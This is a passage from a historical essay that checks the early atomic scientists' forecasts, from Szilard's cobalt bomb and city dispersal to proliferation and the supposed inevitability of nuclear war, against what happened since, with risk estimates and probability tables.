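Bethe then suggested that enough hydrogen bombs might make life impossible, because their neutrons turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. Szilard replied that this would take a very large number of bombs. The bomb tests of the following years supported Szilard. Governments exploded about 440 megatons in the atmosphere, and carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere nearly doubled. Plants and oceans then absorbed about half of the excess within fifteen years, which Bethe had not allowed for.

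Szilard worried about a bomb designed to poison the earth. The heavy hydrogen in a hydrogen bomb could be surrounded with an element that becomes dangerously radioactive when it absorbs neutrons. The explosion would scatter the element as dust, which would settle over the whole earth during the next few years. For an element that stayed radioactive for about five years, Szilard calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, produced by about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be plenty to kill everybody. He thought a government facing defeat might threaten to do this, and that its enemies would not dare to assume it was bluffing.

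Newspapers simplified the claim and made it less accurate. NZPA's *Power of New Bomb* reported that the scientists said "one hydrogen bomb" could kill everyone in the world. Szilard had spoken of bombs in the plural, and Brown had imagined either one large explosion or a series of smaller ones. If all 500 tons burned, they would release between 10,000 and 40,000 megatons, equivalent to hundreds or thousands of Castle Bravo explosions.

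Other physicists reacted with "astonishment or distaste", according to Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria*. They objected that nobody knew how much continuous radiation would kill a person, or how hydrogen bombs would work. Robert Bacher, who had helped build the wartime bomb, complained in Engineering and Science's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that some statements described real physical possibilities that were too improbable to consider seriously for the moment. Neither criticism shows that Szilard's arithmetic was wrong.

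James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked it. The newspaper report *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report* gives his findings. He thought that cobalt was the only practical element, and that a bomb that could kill almost everyone might be possible in five or ten years at a minimum cost of $4 billion to $40 billion. He doubted that it could kill everyone, and thought some areas would remain relatively uncontaminated (The Harvard Crimson, 1950).

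A rough calculation with modern figures also supports Szilard's number, given his assumptions. If 50 tons of neutrons turned ordinary cobalt into radioactive cobalt, and the dust settled evenly over the earth, someone living outdoors would receive between 10 and 20 sieverts in the first year. Four or five sieverts, received all at once, kill about half of those exposed. But a solid building can cut the dose by a factor of ten or more, and most people would survive one or two sieverts spread over a year, though with a higher risk of cancer. Real dust would also fall unevenly. Szilard was right that such a weapon could kill an enormous number of people, but probably wrong that it could kill everybody. No country is publicly known to have built one.

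The four scientists made a more serious mistake about the ordinary hydrogen bomb. Szilard said that, apart from the carbon, it would not cause greater radioactivity, and nobody corrected him. The Bravo bomb got much of its force from splitting uranium wrapped around the hydrogen fuel, which also produced a huge amount of fallout. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away, and one of the crew died. The American government later said that the fallout had seriously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. The scientists' 1950 discussion gave listeners no warning of this danger from the hydrogen bombs that both countries went on to build, though it did warn them about a cobalt bomb, which nobody built.

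### Delivery, smuggling and the dispersal of cities

Szilard thought that hydrogen bombs might easily turn out too heavy to deliver, which would tempt a country to let the westerly winds carry the radioactivity to its enemy. Weight was a problem for only a few years. By 1958 the United States had megaton warheads weighing less than a ton, and the Soviet Union had tested a missile that could reach America. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Ridenour had already predicted the cruise missile in 1946.

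Franck's group and Condon had feared that bombs would be smuggled into enemy cities. Nobody is known to have done this, and missiles also help explain why. Smuggling was physically possible, since by the 1960s the American army had an atomic demolition charge that one soldier could carry. But a government that hid bombs abroad would have had to trust its agents with them for years, and if even one bomb was discovered, a war might have started before the government was ready. A missile could hit the same city in half an hour without those risks.

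Time quoted Condon as calling sabotage "an attractive possibility for an aggressor". That overrated its appeal to states. Read only as a warning that saboteurs *may* plant bombs, his claim can't be scored as right or wrong. Oelrich, writing for the Federation in 2007, called Condon's chapter "frighteningly relevant" because of what small groups can now do, but no such group has obtained a bomb.

The forecasts about dispersing cities were specific enough to check. According to Leviero, Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to relocate its industries and population, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years. On the Round Table in 1950, he said he expected Americans to spend at least $15 billion a year on dispersal, beginning with the coastal cities. He said a general dispersal would move 30 to 60 million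 people, or 20 to 40 percent of the population, under much stricter controls than in wartime. He called it "lunacy" to enter the arms race without such measures and predicted that the country would be forced to take them.

Neither country did anything like it. Millions of Americans moved to the suburbs in the 1950s, but mostly because of cars, cheap mortgages and the wish for a house and garden, and they usually stayed near the same cities. Szilard had also forecast that general defense spending would reach $25 billion a year within a few years, or $40 billion including dispersal. By 1953, during the Korean War, the United States was spending about $50 billion a year on defense, almost none of it on moving cities. He was right that the race would be extremely expensive, but wrong to assume that a government would do what he considered the only sane thing.

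### Military dictatorship

In his chapter of *One World or None*, Urey forecast that Americans would lose their freedom to a rigid military dictatorship long before any bombs fell. Generals would meet in secret and control homes and industries, and secret police would hunt for spies everywhere. Time quoted him as saying that the same would happen in every country, and that "the end will be deadly fear everywhere".

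The secrecy came quickly. In the spring of 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, ordered *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine stopped the presses, and 3,000 copies with the original text were burned, according to the newspaper report *Hydrogen Bomb*. That spring the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) carried an article on loyalty tests for science students. Bacher had little patience with alarm about the hydrogen bomb, but in a talk that Laurence quoted in *The Hell Bomb*, he warned that the country was "dangerously close to abandoning" free speech and open discussion.

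Urey had expected generals to rule, but the country did not become a dictatorship. Americans kept electing their presidents, and in 1951 Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, his commander in Korea and one of the most popular soldiers in the country, without any threat of a coup. The bomb did concentrate power in the president, an elected civilian who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

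The Federation of American Scientists judged in 2007 that Urey was "right on target" about fear and secrecy. That judgment leaves out his boldest prediction, dictatorship. His whole forecast was partly right for the United States and is hard to test for the Soviet Union, which had secret police and a dictator long before it had a bomb.

### How many countries would build one

Seitz and Bethe wrote that almost any industrial nation could be producing bombs in about five years. This was a claim about capability, but many readers probably took it as a forecast that countries would build them. By the early 1960s American politicians were making that forecast explicitly. In a debate with Richard Nixon in October 1960, John F. Kennedy said there were signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. The British writer C. P. Snow made a similar forecast that year.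 In March 1963, as president, Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless his efforts to prevent it succeeded.

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China were the five nuclear states at the end of 1964. Israel probably had a bomb by 1970, though it has never said so, and India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. Pakistan and North Korea followed. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990. There are nine nuclear states today. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, and all three sent them to Russia.

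Kennedy's 1960 forecast was wrong if "capacity" meant having bombs. His 1963 forecast is better regarded as void, because it was conditional and governments then acted. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned President Johnson about the spread of nuclear weapons and urged him to seek a treaty. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. This is decent evidence that the warnings helped prevent what they predicted, though many countries might have chosen not to build bombs anyway.

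Seitz and Bethe were more accurate about countries' ability to build a bomb. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that more than 40 countries could turn their civilian nuclear programs to making weapons. Only ten countries have ever built one, so a forecast that every capable country would do so would have overestimated the number about fourfold.

The three countries Gordin picks out from Seitz and Bethe's survey show how far a country's choices about the bomb could differ from what it was capable of. Russia built the bomb at great human cost. Switzerland set up a secret study group in 1945 and did not finally abandon the idea of a bomb until 1988. Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, revealed it in 1983, and agreed with its rival Brazil in 1991 that each would inspect the other.

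Sweden came closer to building a bomb than Switzerland did. Soon after the war, *Time* reported that Swedish physicists were working without military censors, were getting two large underground cyclotrons and were evidently planning a reactor. The country had uranium, good engineers and a weapons program that lasted into the 1960s. Its leaders decided that a small arsenal would cost too much and might make Sweden a target, and they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

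Other governments had different reasons for holding back. West Germany and Japan relied on American promises to defend them. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programs but stopped under American pressure. For many countries, building a bomb would have led a neighbor to build one too, leaving both worse off. These reasons are political rather than technical, so a change in politics could weaken any of them. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at SIPRI, told DW (2026) that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. Both now rely on a nuclear-armed alliance, and neither is building its own weapons.

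## The claim that nuclear war was nearly certain

Many atomic scientists expected the arms race to end in war, and some called that war inevitable. They used "inevitable" for three different claims: that nuclear war would come someday, that it would probably come by some date, or that any war that broke out would become nuclear. The record since 1945 is strong evidence against the second claim but almost none against the first. Whether it is evidence against the third depends on what the scientists meant by "war".

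### Sure to come, at no stated time

Einstein forecast war in the *Atlantic Monthly* in the autumn of 1945, in an article that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, he wrote that wars were inevitable as long as powerful nations remained sovereign. He said he was not trying to predict when war would come, "but only that it is sure to come". His forecast was based on history rather than physics, since he thought war had been just as inevitable before the bomb, which had changed only how destructive it would be.

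Time reported that the broadcaster Raymond Swing had ghost-written the article, so some of the wording may be Swing's. But Einstein (1945) expressed the same view privately that November, when he wrote to a friend that national sovereignty made an arms race inevitable and that the race made future wars inevitable. He recognized that fear of the bomb could deter a war or drive a government to start a preventive one, but he didn't explain why he expected the second effect to be stronger.

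Without a date, the forecast cannot be scored. It is also compatible with a fairly low risk in any given year. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, war would be practically certain in the long run, but the average wait would be 100 years, and there would be an even chance of getting through the first 69. Einstein had expressly declined to give a date, so anyone who took "inevitable" to mean within the next ten years was adding one.

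War isn't certain even in the long run if the risk keeps falling. If the risk is 2 percent a year in the first decade and halves each decade after that, the chance that war never comes is about 67 percent. Einstein's argument required the risk to stay high for as long as nations were sovereign, and his only support for this was that war had been inevitable in the past.

He was not consistent about it either. In a second *Atlantic* article in 1947, excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he was certain that world government would come in time, "even if there is another world war", which treats the war as a possibility. His view of the damage changed too. In 1945 he did not believe an atomic war would wipe out civilization, because enough thinking people and books would survive to restore it. A year later he presented the Emergency Committee's fifth statement, that atomic bombs would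 "surely" destroy civilization. The two views can just about be reconciled, since a civilization that needs restoring has in some sense been destroyed, but the public heard the more frightening one.

### Szilard on believing that war is inevitable

Late in 1947 Szilard warned that the belief in inevitable war was itself dangerous. He had written a letter to Stalin and asked the Attorney General for permission to send it, because the Logan Act of 1799 restricts private dealings with foreign governments. When he did not get permission, he published the letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In *To Stalin*, he reported that more and more Americans who could think for themselves were telling him privately that war with Russia was inevitable. He wrote that war really would be inevitable once the American people closed their minds on the subject.

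He thought that while the United States still had a monopoly on the bomb, Americans who were sure of a war had a reason to want it before the Soviet Union could bomb their cities. People working for peace would start to feel they were only postponing a war that would be more terrible the later it came. After that, a clumsy general in the Balkans or an admiral in the Mediterranean could set it off. At least one eminent bomb scientist did reason this way. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on implosion but took no part in the scientists' campaign, thought war with the Soviet Union so likely that he favored striking first.

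Szilard's forecast has a condition, a time and a rough probability, which is more than most of his colleagues offered. He thought that if relations kept deteriorating for six months, events would "more likely than not" pass out of the two governments' control. Relations did keep deteriorating, as Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June. But the Americans and British supplied the city by air, both sides avoided shooting, and Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. Szilard was wrong, though not by much, with a Brier score of 0.36 if "more likely than not" means 60 percent.

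Szilard's argument was awkward for his own side. A few months earlier, TIME reported, Urey, who sat on the same committee, had said that war would be inevitable once the Russians could make bombs. Urey wanted to frighten people into accepting international control, but by Szilard's reasoning his warning could also lead them to support a preventive war.

Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, came close to giving a probability of war. In an editorial printed with Szilard's letter, he credited Szilard with seeing that only the "miracle" of a comprehensive settlement could prevent war between the two powers. He added that Fermi had defined a miracle as an event with a 10 percent chance. That was partly a joke, but taken literally it puts the chance of war at about 90 percent, and the two powers never reached such a settlement.

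### Wars that did not become nuclear

The Korean War was only the first test of the fifth statement in Princeton Alumni Weekly's list, that the combatants would use atomic bombs if war broke out. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's 2005 Nobel lecture in economics, covers many of the later cases. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did Israel in 1973, Britain in the Falklands or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Most of their enemies had no bombs to retaliate with, and the Americans and the Soviets accepted defeat rather than use their nuclear weapons.

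Nuclear states have also fought each other, though never on a large scale. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, and several hundred soldiers died on each side. The two countries fought again for four days in May 2025.

| What "war" means in the fifth statement | Wars that met the condition | Verdict |
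|---|---|---|
| Any war involving a nuclear state | Korea, Vietnam, the Falklands, Afghanistan, Ukraine and others | Wrong |
| Any fighting between two nuclear states | The Soviet-Chinese border in 1969, India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025 | Wrong |
| An all-out war between nuclear powers | None | Void |

The Committee's expectation was reasonable as a guess about official policy. Schelling recounts that in 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained about a "taboo" on nuclear weapons and wanted to remove it. Within weeks Eisenhower approved a policy document that treated nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. In 1955 he told reporters that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. But he never used them, and in 1964 President Johnson said there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon".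 Schelling thinks that each year without nuclear use made the next use harder to justify. None of the six statements allowed for the possibility that not using nuclear weapons would become a habit.

*A statement on nuclear weapons* (1955), the press release for a manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and a group of scientists including Einstein, worded the claim better. It predicted that governments would certainly make and use nuclear weapons in a "great war", even if they had agreed to ban them. The prediction clearly applies only to a great war, and there has not been one since. "Certainly" still seems too strong. European armies held large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War and largely refrained from using it on the battlefield, and the scientists knew this in 1946. Soviet spending suggests that the Soviet government also had doubts. Schelling points out that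 in the 1960s it officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it paid for aircraft to carry conventional bombs, which would have been useless if its official position had been right.

### C. P. Snow's certainty

C. P. Snow made the boldest forecast with a time limit in 1960. He was a novelist trained as a scientist, and had spent the Second World War recruiting technical staff for the British government. He had not worked on the bomb and did not belong to the atomic scientists' movement, but he claimed to be saying what every physical scientist knew.

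In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow argued that plutonium is relatively easy to make and that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with bombs in perhaps six years. If enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness", which he called a statistical truth. He said governments could accept a restriction of nuclear armaments, beginning, "just as a token", with an agreement to stop tests. He admitted that this carried risks. Without such an agreement, he expected the arms race to accelerate and other countries to join it. China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and some of those bombs would be "going off" within ten. He called this course a certainty of disaster, and said that no sane man would hesitate between a risk and a certainty.

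Schelling remembered Snow calling thermonuclear war a "mathematical certainty". That phrase is not in the speech, and Snow's forecast was broader, since a single accidental explosion would have fulfilled it.

| Snow's alternative to arms control | What happened |
|---|---|
| No agreement on tests | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban in August 1963 |
| The Soviet-American race accelerates | Their combined stock grew from about 20,000 bombs in 1960 to about 38,000 in 1970 |
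| China and several other states have a stock by the end of 1966 | China did, and so did France, which had tested its first bomb before the speech |
| Some of those bombs go off by the end of 1970 | None did, except in tests |

In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs also crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Both times the conventional explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but it did not set off a nuclear explosion.

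Snow's statistical argument is valid in form, but it depends on each bomb's yearly risk of exploding, which he didn't know. The world had an average of roughly 35,000 bombs during the 1960s. For a 95 percent chance of at least one explosion in ten years, each bomb would have needed a plausible-sounding yearly risk of about 1 in 120,000, assuming that the bombs were independent and equally dangerous. Since 1945 the world's arsenals have added up to more than two million bomb-years (one bomb existing for one year). At that rate, at least 17 accidental or unauthorized explosions would be expected, but there have been none. Engineers added locks and safety devices, governments stopped flying armed bombers on routine patrols, and the rate was evidently much lower than Snow's argument required.

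### Whether the test ban voids Snow's forecast

Snow made his forecast conditional on there being no agreement on tests, and an agreement came less than three years later. There is a simple case for calling the forecast void, since he had asked only for a token agreement. The treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in the oceans and in outer space. It also had a real effect. In an article carried by the Federation of American Scientists, Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, wrote that the accumulated tonnage of nuclear explosions had been doubling every three years before the ban. The treaty was also part of a wider thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, which included a direct line between Washington and Moscow and could well have made folly and madness less likely.

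The treaty, however, moved American and Soviet tests underground, and each country carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and tested in the open air. Snow wanted the test agreement to be the beginning of a restriction of armaments, but the two main powers put no limits on their missiles until 1972. His reasoning depended on the number of bombs and the number of states that had them. Both kept growing, so by his own argument the explosions should still have come.

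The literal reading seems fairer. Snow chose his condition and said in advance that a token would do as a start, so it would be harsh to raise the requirement afterwards. By the rules used here, his forecast is void. But it avoids a score only because of its wording. Governments reached a partial agreement and continued the arms race, which was neither of the courses he had described, and the bombs still didn't go off. If Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on the test ban in 1963, it is hard to believe that an explosion by 1970 would have become certain. If the forecast had counted, its literal certainty would have received a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

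### What 77 years can prove

By August 2026, 77 years had passed since the first Soviet test without a nuclear war. A forecast with no deadline, like Urey's, can still be tested indirectly by calculating how likely that outcome would be if the danger had been as great as he thought. If the chance of nuclear war in each year is *p*, the chance of avoiding it for all 77 years is (1 − *p*) to the 77th power.

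| Yearly risk | Chance of war in any ten years | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 93% |
| 1% | 10% | 46% |
| 2% | 18% | 21% |
| 5% | 40% | 2% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.03% |
| 26% | 95% | About 1 in 10 billion |

If Urey's "inevitable" meant a 95 percent chance of nuclear war within thirty years of the first Soviet bomb, the implied constant risk was about 9.5 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would be about 1 in 2,000, so its absence is very strong evidence against the forecast, read this way. It is much weaker evidence about smaller risks. Someone who initially thought annual risks of 1 percent and 10 percent equally likely should now favor 1 percent by about 1,500 to 1, but if the choice were between 1 and 2 percent, the odds would be only about 2 to 1. By the usual 5 percent standard of statistics, 77 years without nuclear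 war rule out only constant annual risks above about 3.8 percent.

The table assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. Both assumptions are false, but the first matters less than it seems to. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and half a percent in each of the other 76 years, the chance of no war is 46 percent, the same as for a steady risk of 1 percent a year. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war could therefore include one year of very high risk. The calculation applies to next year only if next year resembles the past, and a new arms race or several new nuclear states would be a good reason to think it won't.

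### The near misses

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was probably the most dangerous of these gambles. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, is said to have put them at 1 percent. The two men sat in the same meetings, so differences in what they knew can explain little of the gap.

Some of what they did not know supports Kennedy. Graves (2019) notes in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* that the crisis ended less than 48 hours before a planned American invasion of Cuba, whose planners wrongly assumed that there were no Soviet nuclear warheads on the island. At a conference in 1992, Fidel Castro told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, that the warheads would have been used if the United States had invaded. During the crisis, American ships also dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine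 to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

Later scares mostly came from faulty warning systems. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, describes the best-known ones:

- In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on American warning screens as a real one.
- In 1980 a faulty computer chip twice produced false reports of incoming missiles.
- On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence that it was one.
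- In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear command exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials seem to have suspected that it was cover for an attack. Historians still disagree about how seriously their leaders took it.
- In January 1995 Russian officers brought President Yeltsin the case with the nuclear launch codes because a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American missile.

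These incidents are evidence that the risk was not negligible, but it is hard to conclude more from them. In each case, something failed and someone caught the failure. A system that produced ten false alarms and caught all ten might be dangerously error-prone or very good at catching errors. To tell which, we would need to know how close each alarm came to going uncaught, and in most cases that is a matter of opinion.

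### Estimates of the risk

Lundgren tried to estimate a probability from this history by considering three routes to war. For crises, he started from the average of Kennedy's and Bundy's figures, about 21 percent. He then lowered it because no war had followed, and assumed that the Cold War contained as much danger as two Cuban crises, which gave 14 percent. For accidents and false alarms, he listed mishaps, weighted them by how dangerous they looked, and estimated how often one would be mistaken for a real attack, which gave 35 percent. Together the two routes come to about 44 percent for the Cold War. He reached 61 percent by adding the chance that a large conventional war would break out and turn nuclear, and by allowing for crises and mishaps that could have happened but did not. The abstract's "greater than 50 percent" refers to the 61 percent figure.

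Many of Lundgren's inputs are guesses. He assumed, for instance, that a major military provocation would lead to nuclear war half the time. His estimate fell from 61 percent to 16 percent when he made all his main assumptions more optimistic by a factor of two, and rose to 95 percent when he made them more pessimistic by the same factor.

Lundgren's treatment of Petrov is the easiest part of his estimate to dispute, and a large part of the estimate depends on it. Petrov's is the only case in the model of a mishap mistaken for an attack, although Petrov reported that there was no attack. Lundgren classifies it this way because the Soviet procedures had failed and Petrov had departed from them. Without that case, Lundgren's figure falls from 35 to 15 percent for mishaps, and from 44 to about 27 percent for crises and mishaps together.

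Graves used a simpler method. He counted only two serious incidents, in 1962 and 1983, which gave an average of 57 years between them, and guessed that such an incident would lead to war a little under half the time. He reported an 11 percent chance of nuclear war in the next 40 years, though combining his two averages gives about 27 percent. When someone dismissed such work as "rank speculation", he answered that refusing to speculate in practice means treating the risk as negligible. That goes too far, because people insure their houses without estimating the chance of a fire, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a nuclear war does need at least a rough idea of the odds.

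Graves also collected eight published estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war. Six gave single figures, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.4 percent, with Lundgren's the highest. One of the other two gave a range that reached 7 percent. Graves rejected 7 percent as a constant rate because it would have made a nuclear war since 1949 about 99 percent likely.

Surveys of experts have mostly given figures in or below this range, with one big exception. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked more than 80 specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their average answer was about 29 percent, and no attack occurred. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, the median nuclear expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median for a group of forecasters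 with good records on other questions was 1 percent. These estimates are equivalent to about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year, though they leave out any smaller use of nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown whether the experts' greater knowledge of the subject or the forecasters' better records matter more when predicting an event that has never happened.

Even the highest of these modern estimates, Lundgren's 61 percent, is far below near-certainty. It covers the 44 years of the Cold War, which works out to about 2.1 percent a year, or 19 percent a decade. A person in 1946 could have estimated a similar rate from the dates of past world wars.

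### Survivors always find that they survived

One objection to this calculation is that if a nuclear war had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count the peaceful years. Anyone alive to estimate the risk will look back on a past without such a war, whether the risk was 1 percent a year or 10 percent. On this view, the peaceful years can't be used to estimate the risk, because people could not have observed anything else.

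The astronomer Martin Rees made a related but more modest point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012). He argued that a person who plays Russian roulette with one or two bullets will probably survive, but that surviving does not show that playing was wise. This is true, but it concerns whether the gamble was worth taking. A player who survived seventy pulls of the trigger would still have excellent evidence that the gun held fewer bullets than he had feared. The stronger objection is that even this survival is not evidence, because a player who had died would not be there to consider it.

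The objection holds fully only for a war that leaves no survivors. In most forecasts of nuclear war, including the scientists' own, a great many people survive. Einstein guessed that a third of mankind would survive. Let *W* be the chance that a nuclear war has happened by now and *s* the share of people who live through it. Of all the people who might be looking back, the fraction who have seen no nuclear war is (1 − *W*) / (1 − *W* + *sW*). The table uses this formula to compare yearly risks of 1 and 5 percent.

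| Share who survive a war | See peace if the risk is 1% a year | See peace if it is 5% a year | How strongly peace favors 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 46% | 2% | 24 to 1 |
| One third (Einstein) | 72% | 6% | 13 to 1 |
| One fifth (Lundgren) | 81% | 9% | 9 to 1 |
| One in fifty | 98% | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

Using Einstein's figure for the death toll makes the evidence about half as strong, but it is still strong. The one-in-fifty row comes from Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner. Graves reports his view that a large war would darken the sky and starve 98 percent of humanity. If Ellsberg was right, 77 years of peace are rather weak evidence about the risk of such a war. The formula also assumes that each of us should reason as if picked at random from everyone who might be looking back. Philosophers dispute this assumption, and rejecting it could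 make the objection weaker or stronger.

The objection is also weak for small uses of nuclear weapons. One bomb on a Korean battlefield or an accidental nuclear explosion in North Carolina would have left nearly the whole world alive to record it. If the danger had been very high all along, and was hidden only because survivors are the ones looking back, at least a few of these smaller disasters should have happened since Nagasaki, but none has.

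It is an even weaker defense of the scientists' forecasts, which mostly concerned the next few years. In 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union had only about 300 bombs between them. Graves cites a modern estimate that a war between India and Pakistan with at least 100 bombs could starve two billion people outside the fighting, which would be a catastrophe but would leave most people alive. If war had followed soon after the first Soviet bomb, as Urey's warning suggested, many people would have survived to confirm that he was right.

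## "One world or none": whether there were only two outcomes

The decades without a nuclear war also bear on the movement's best-known slogan, "one world or none". The phrase was older than the scientists' campaign, since The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) carried it in a headline twelve days after Hiroshima. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. As long as states are free to make war, they will sooner or later fight a great one.
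2. They will fight it with atomic bombs.
3. That war will destroy civilization.

If all three premises are true, states must give up the power to make war or civilization will end. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who thinks there was another outcome must reject one of them. The easiest to reject is that sovereign states are bound to fight. Armed rivals might deter each other for decades with little trust or agreement, and so far the nuclear powers have avoided a great war under roughly those conditions.

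### Two meanings of "one world"

The scientists disagreed about how much had to change. Franck and colleagues thought that even without an authority able to prevent all war, a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race might be enough. Barnard and colleagues also proposed a limited plan, in which an international agency would take over only the dangerous activities and leave as much of the remaining research as possible to governments and private bodies.

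In a letter of November 1945, Einstein complained that physicists shied away from the only real conclusion, a world government that alone had military power. He blamed "sloppy intellects" for hoping that some clever compromise would be easier. Urey and a group of scientists at Oak Ridge also campaigned for world government. According to the online magazine Inkstick, four of the Oak Ridge scientists wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics, asking whether to set up a world government immediately or let the United Nations grow into one. More than 100 replied.

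Einstein (1947), in *Atomic War or Peace*, proposed a world government whose member states would pool their armed forces and keep only local police, and whose citizens would elect representatives by secret ballot. If the Soviet Union refused to join, the others should go ahead without it, keep no military secrets and let Soviet observers attend every session. He admitted there was "great peril" in this.

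Einstein's version follows from the premises better than international control does. Control of atomic energy leaves states free to make war, so if sovereign states are bound to fight, they will fight anyway. Brodie thought both sides would then probably race to build bombs, and whichever had them first would be enormously tempted to use them before the other caught up. He concluded that a great war was more likely to stay non-nuclear if both sides had plenty of bombs from the start than if neither had any. So international control could only have postponed the disaster, unless the scientists were too pessimistic about sovereignty and states could keep such an agreement for good.

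World government would not have removed the danger completely either. Einstein wanted to forbid members to leave, and he recognized that this risked civil war. Harold Stassen, an American politician, had proposed a more modest scheme that would give all atomic bombs to an international police force with five bases. In *The Absolute Weapon*, a book by five scholars at Yale (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), Arnold Wolfers objected that if war between the United States and the Soviet Union seemed imminent, both would rush to seize the bombs, so everything would depend on where the bases were. A true world state might have guarded its bombs better, but its provinces could still have fought over them.

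### Why Franck's group rejected deterrence

The scientists were aware of the third outcome. In June 1945 Franck and colleagues considered whether "fear of overwhelming retaliation" could keep the United States safe, and rejected the idea mainly because a rival who felt outgunned might strike first. They argued that American industry could provide more and better bombs, but that no number of them would prevent a surprise attack, and that no other kind of warfare favored the aggressor so heavily.

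The scientists also doubted that retaliation would be adequate compensation for millions of dead Americans. They were treating retaliation as a response to an attack, though its main use is as a threat to deter one. They were also thinking about American superiority, not about two countries that could each ruin the other.

Yet later in the same report they wrote that Russia would "shudder" at the possible destruction of Moscow and Leningrad. They took this as a reason to expect that Soviet leaders would want an agreement, but it was just as good a reason to expect them to avoid a nuclear war even if there was no agreement.

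The scientists' fear of a surprise attack was sensible, though, until silos and submarines protected the retaliatory force. Franck's group also made a weaker claim than the slogan, writing only that an arms race was "likely to lead" to war.

### Brodie and his colleagues

In 1946, Brodie complained that the people who had the public's ear assumed man must be "obsolete or fully ripe for the millennium" (quoted in Krepon 2014, *Brodie at the Beginning*). He thought someone should examine the other possibilities first.

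Brodie's emphasis on retaliation led him to redefine the main purpose of the military, which until then had been to win wars: "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He wanted the retaliatory force kept away from cities, spread over many large reservations and partly underground. A fleet carrying atomic bombs, hidden in the ocean, would give an aggressor one more thing to worry about. This is a fair outline of the silos and submarines of the 1960s, although he thought the fleet was probably not essential.

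Brodie was also better than the physicists at judging what Americans would put up with. Some planners wanted to break up the cities at an estimated cost of $300 billion. Brodie said the program did not have the slightest chance of acceptance, while Szilard still believed in 1950 that the country would be forced into something like it. Wolfers correctly judged that no American government could win public support for a preventive war. He was also right that the American atomic monopoly would not force the Soviet Union to make concessions in Eastern Europe, because Soviet leaders knew the United States would not bomb them over it.

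Brodie and his colleagues had a mixed record on weapons. They expected powers other than Britain and Canada to be producing bombs in quantity within five to ten years, and the Soviet Union had about 200 by 1955. But Brodie thought an enormously more powerful bomb, though possible in theory, was unlikely soon or even later. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb less than seven years after he wrote this.

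Brodie forecast that the bomb would on balance be a powerful restraint if an aggressor could be nearly certain of suffering atomic retaliation. That has held up well, though he gave no probability that the restraint would be enough, and he did not forecast a long peace. He pointed out that the horrors of modern war should have been enough of a deterrent before 1939 and had not been. He also worried that a ruler like Hitler could use other people's fear of the bomb for blackmail, until a series of small conquests made war unavoidable. Krepon, who spent his career on arms control, concedes that Brodie made some wrong predictions but thinks "nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future".

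### Orwell and Blackett

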